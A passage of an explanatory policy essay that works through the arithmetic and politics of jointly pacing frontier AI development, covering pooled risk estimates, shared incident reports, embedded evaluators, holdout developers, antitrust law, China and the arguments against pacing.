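Pooling their estimates needn't slow the five developers down much. If their errors are independent, they could cut their common margin from 8 units to 3.6 and run a joint risk of 2.3%. The frontier would then stop an average of 3.6 units short of the threshold, compared with 3.3 units, and nearly five times the risk, when they act separately. Investors should find this the easiest joint limit to accept.

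A developer that wanted a higher limit could exaggerate its estimate. If the developer that believed 86 reported 100, the average would rise from 80 to 82.8 and everyone would go further. The median would stay at 79, so a rule based on the median is safer when developers have reasons to lie. Neither rule will help if all five rely on the same faulty test.

Shared incident reports address the other source of error, harm that has not yet appeared. Suppose five companies run comparable systems at the same level. If that level is past the threshold, each system has a 50% chance of showing a problem within six months. A company that hears only about its own system therefore has a 50% chance of a warning in that time. If all five report promptly and their problems surface independently, the chance that they all receive at least one warning is 97%. If nobody reports a problem, a 2% prior risk that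 the systems have crossed the threshold falls to about 0.06%, compared with 1% for a company that knows only that its own system has shown no problem. Faults that all the systems share might stay hidden in all of them, so the real gain would be smaller.

### Inspectors inside the companies

Companies are reluctant to show competitors their estimates and failures, but an outsider with access to several companies could compare their evidence without passing it on. Under the plan Amodei published in September 2026, described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, every frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei's proposed law would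 require this arrangement, which Diario TI compares to banking supervision.

Nearly every other joint limit needs someone in the position of an embedded evaluator, though embedded evaluators don't slow the frontier by themselves. They could look for dummy tokens, establish when a waiting period began, or check whether chips labelled as serving customers were training a new model. An evaluator that worked in all five companies could also average the companies' estimates and publish only the average.

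thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, blames the gaps in evaluators' access so far largely on intellectual property, which even a well-meaning company wants to hide. The same commentary warns that Meta or xAI could easily game a requirement to write risk reports, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could too if they chose.

Relying on one evaluator creates a different weakness. A discussion in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* refers to METR's "monopoly on trust". If every company used METR's estimate, they would all share its errors, and averaging would not help (the bottom row of the table above). Several evaluators with different methods would cost more but preserve the benefit of independent errors.

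### If one developer stays out

Amodei argues that one company that doesn't comply could put the public in danger, so he wants the rules to be compulsory, as they are for aircraft and medicines. The damage from a single holdout depends on the type of limit. The table assumes five developers who can all step from the frontier, and a holdout that keeps taking one step of 2 each round.

| Joint limit | Frontier's pace if all five take part | Pace if one stays out |
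|---|---|---|
| None | 10 units a round | 10 |
| A ceiling that the members have already reached | 0 | 2 |
| One clock for all | 2 | 4 |
| A joint budget, with steps of 0.4 | 2 | 3.6 |

In every row the holdout weakens the limit, but the frontier still moves at less than half its unrestricted pace, because the holdout has far less of other developers' work to build on. A limit that some developers don't join is therefore more useful than people who worry about a single defector would expect.

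However, the 4 in the shared clock's row applies only if members ignore the holdout's steps. Safety would require those steps to restart the members' clock, but then a holdout that stepped once every waiting time would keep members from ever extending the frontier again. The pace would be 2, all from the holdout's steps, and few companies would stay in such an agreement for long.

None of this holds if developers build only on their own previous models, because a developer outside the agreement may then be the fastest and set the frontier's pace alone. Partial agreements are most useful where developers borrow heavily from one another, which is also where their separate margins most overstate their collective safety.

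With pooled estimates, the joint risk depends on which developer stays out. If the developer that estimated 75 leaves, the other four average 81.25 and stop at 73.25. If the one that estimated 86 leaves, the frontier reaches 78, as before. A holdout chosen at random would leave a joint risk of about 2.3%, almost all of it from the holdout itself. But the most optimistic developer is the most likely to refuse, because accepting the average would lower its limit the most.

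### Law, and an accord without force

Companies have reasons to want someone else to impose these limits. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow." They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed for a joint slowdown, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

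An agreement among the companies themselves may be illegal. US antitrust law is especially strict on agreements between rivals to produce less, and a joint budget for AI progress looks much like a production quota. Amodei conceded in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an unlawful agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

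The legal risk is probably lower for sharing accident reports through an independent evaluator, which doesn't obviously restrict competition, than for ceilings, shared clocks and budgets, which restrict it by design. If a statute set those limits, companies wouldn't have to agree on them among themselves, which may be the best argument for Amodei's legislative route.

The US government has so far encouraged safety measures but not required them. Amodei says that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which isn't binding, advocates industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

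### Developers in China

American politicians worry most about a Chinese holdout. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that with a lead of only six to nine months "every month counts". Amodei accepts part of this argument. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's view that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

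Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. The policies implied that a larger lead was always better. If no lead is large enough, the argument for keeping a lead rules out every joint limit, whatever the evidence about danger.

Under an American ceiling on capability, Chinese companies could keep learning from American models until they caught up. Beyond that ceiling, they would have no one to follow and far less computing power than their American rivals. A cap on American research computing would shrink the American lead, but ChinaTalk doubts that it would eliminate it, because each gain in capability takes a multiple of the computing power needed for the previous one. For the same reason, such caps would slow American companies less than the size of the cut suggests.

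China could also take part, although Beijing's first reaction was hostile. According to Alberto, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. But Amodei notes that the White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline wouldn't limit anyone's pace, but it would give companies in both countries warnings that they now lack. Lifland would go much further and have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it was serious, then negotiate an international slowdown.

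### The case against pacing

Opponents of joint limits can accept the arithmetic and still object that it depends on a threshold nobody has seen. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the next 1,000 units instead of the next 100, five developers taking turns run a 1% risk in the first round, and cutting their pace by four-fifths lowers that risk by only 0.8 percentage points. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who took part in ChinaTalk's discussion, argues that nobody can measure even the frontier. Opponents can therefore say that a regulator would be placing an unproven ceiling on something it can't measure, without knowing where the threshold is.

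Delay, by contrast, harms identifiable people. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, warn that slowing AI could postpone cures for diseases and abundant robotic labour. If faster AI progress would save a million lives a year, a year's delay would mean a million more deaths, whether or not a threshold exists. Delay can also add danger by exposing people for longer to whatever risks current systems carry. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who favours a pause in research on better training methods, also worries that systems or techniques held back for safety would leak or be stolen (quoted in thezvi (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

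The limits might also restrain the wrong companies. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, with colleagues, are unsure whether the benefits of pacing exceed its drawbacks. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they say any intervention should avoid penalising the more cautious companies and countries, and should avoid new regulators that a few large companies could use to entrench their power. A joint budget divided among five existing companies could fail on both counts, because it would bind those that report honestly and newcomers would have to ask incumbents for a share.

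Opponents would instead make developers pay for the harm they cause, which doesn't require coordination. In the reservoir calculation, raising a developer's share of the loss from 1% to 20% cut the risk it would accept from about 50% to 2.5%. Liability law that raised developers' share this much might reduce risk more than any waiting period, and each company could still choose its own pace.

Liability works well for harms that a company can survive and pay for. It works much less well for a catastrophe, because a bankrupt company pays only what it has, and after a large enough disaster there may be no court to sue in. Amodei and thezvi want to keep liability and add regulation.

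The rest of the case depends on how bad a crossing would be and whether extra time would prevent it. A year's delay that leads to a million deaths is worth accepting only if it lowers the chance of a disaster that kills ten million people by more than 10 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from a year. If the disaster would kill all eight billion people, a reduction of about 0.0125 percentage points would be enough. Someone who thinks human extinction is a realistic outcome can therefore support a delay that seems absurd to someone who expects large but recoverable accidents, even if they agree about everything else. Neither should support a delay that doesn't improve safeguards.

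Despite their doubts, Fist and colleagues recommend that the United States define in advance when automated AI research would pose severe risks, give officials a clearer view of what companies are doing, and develop technology that lets parties who distrust each other verify an agreement. If automated research crossed that threshold, they would want companies to move resources away from the riskiest work, much as Larsen and Dean want them to do from January.
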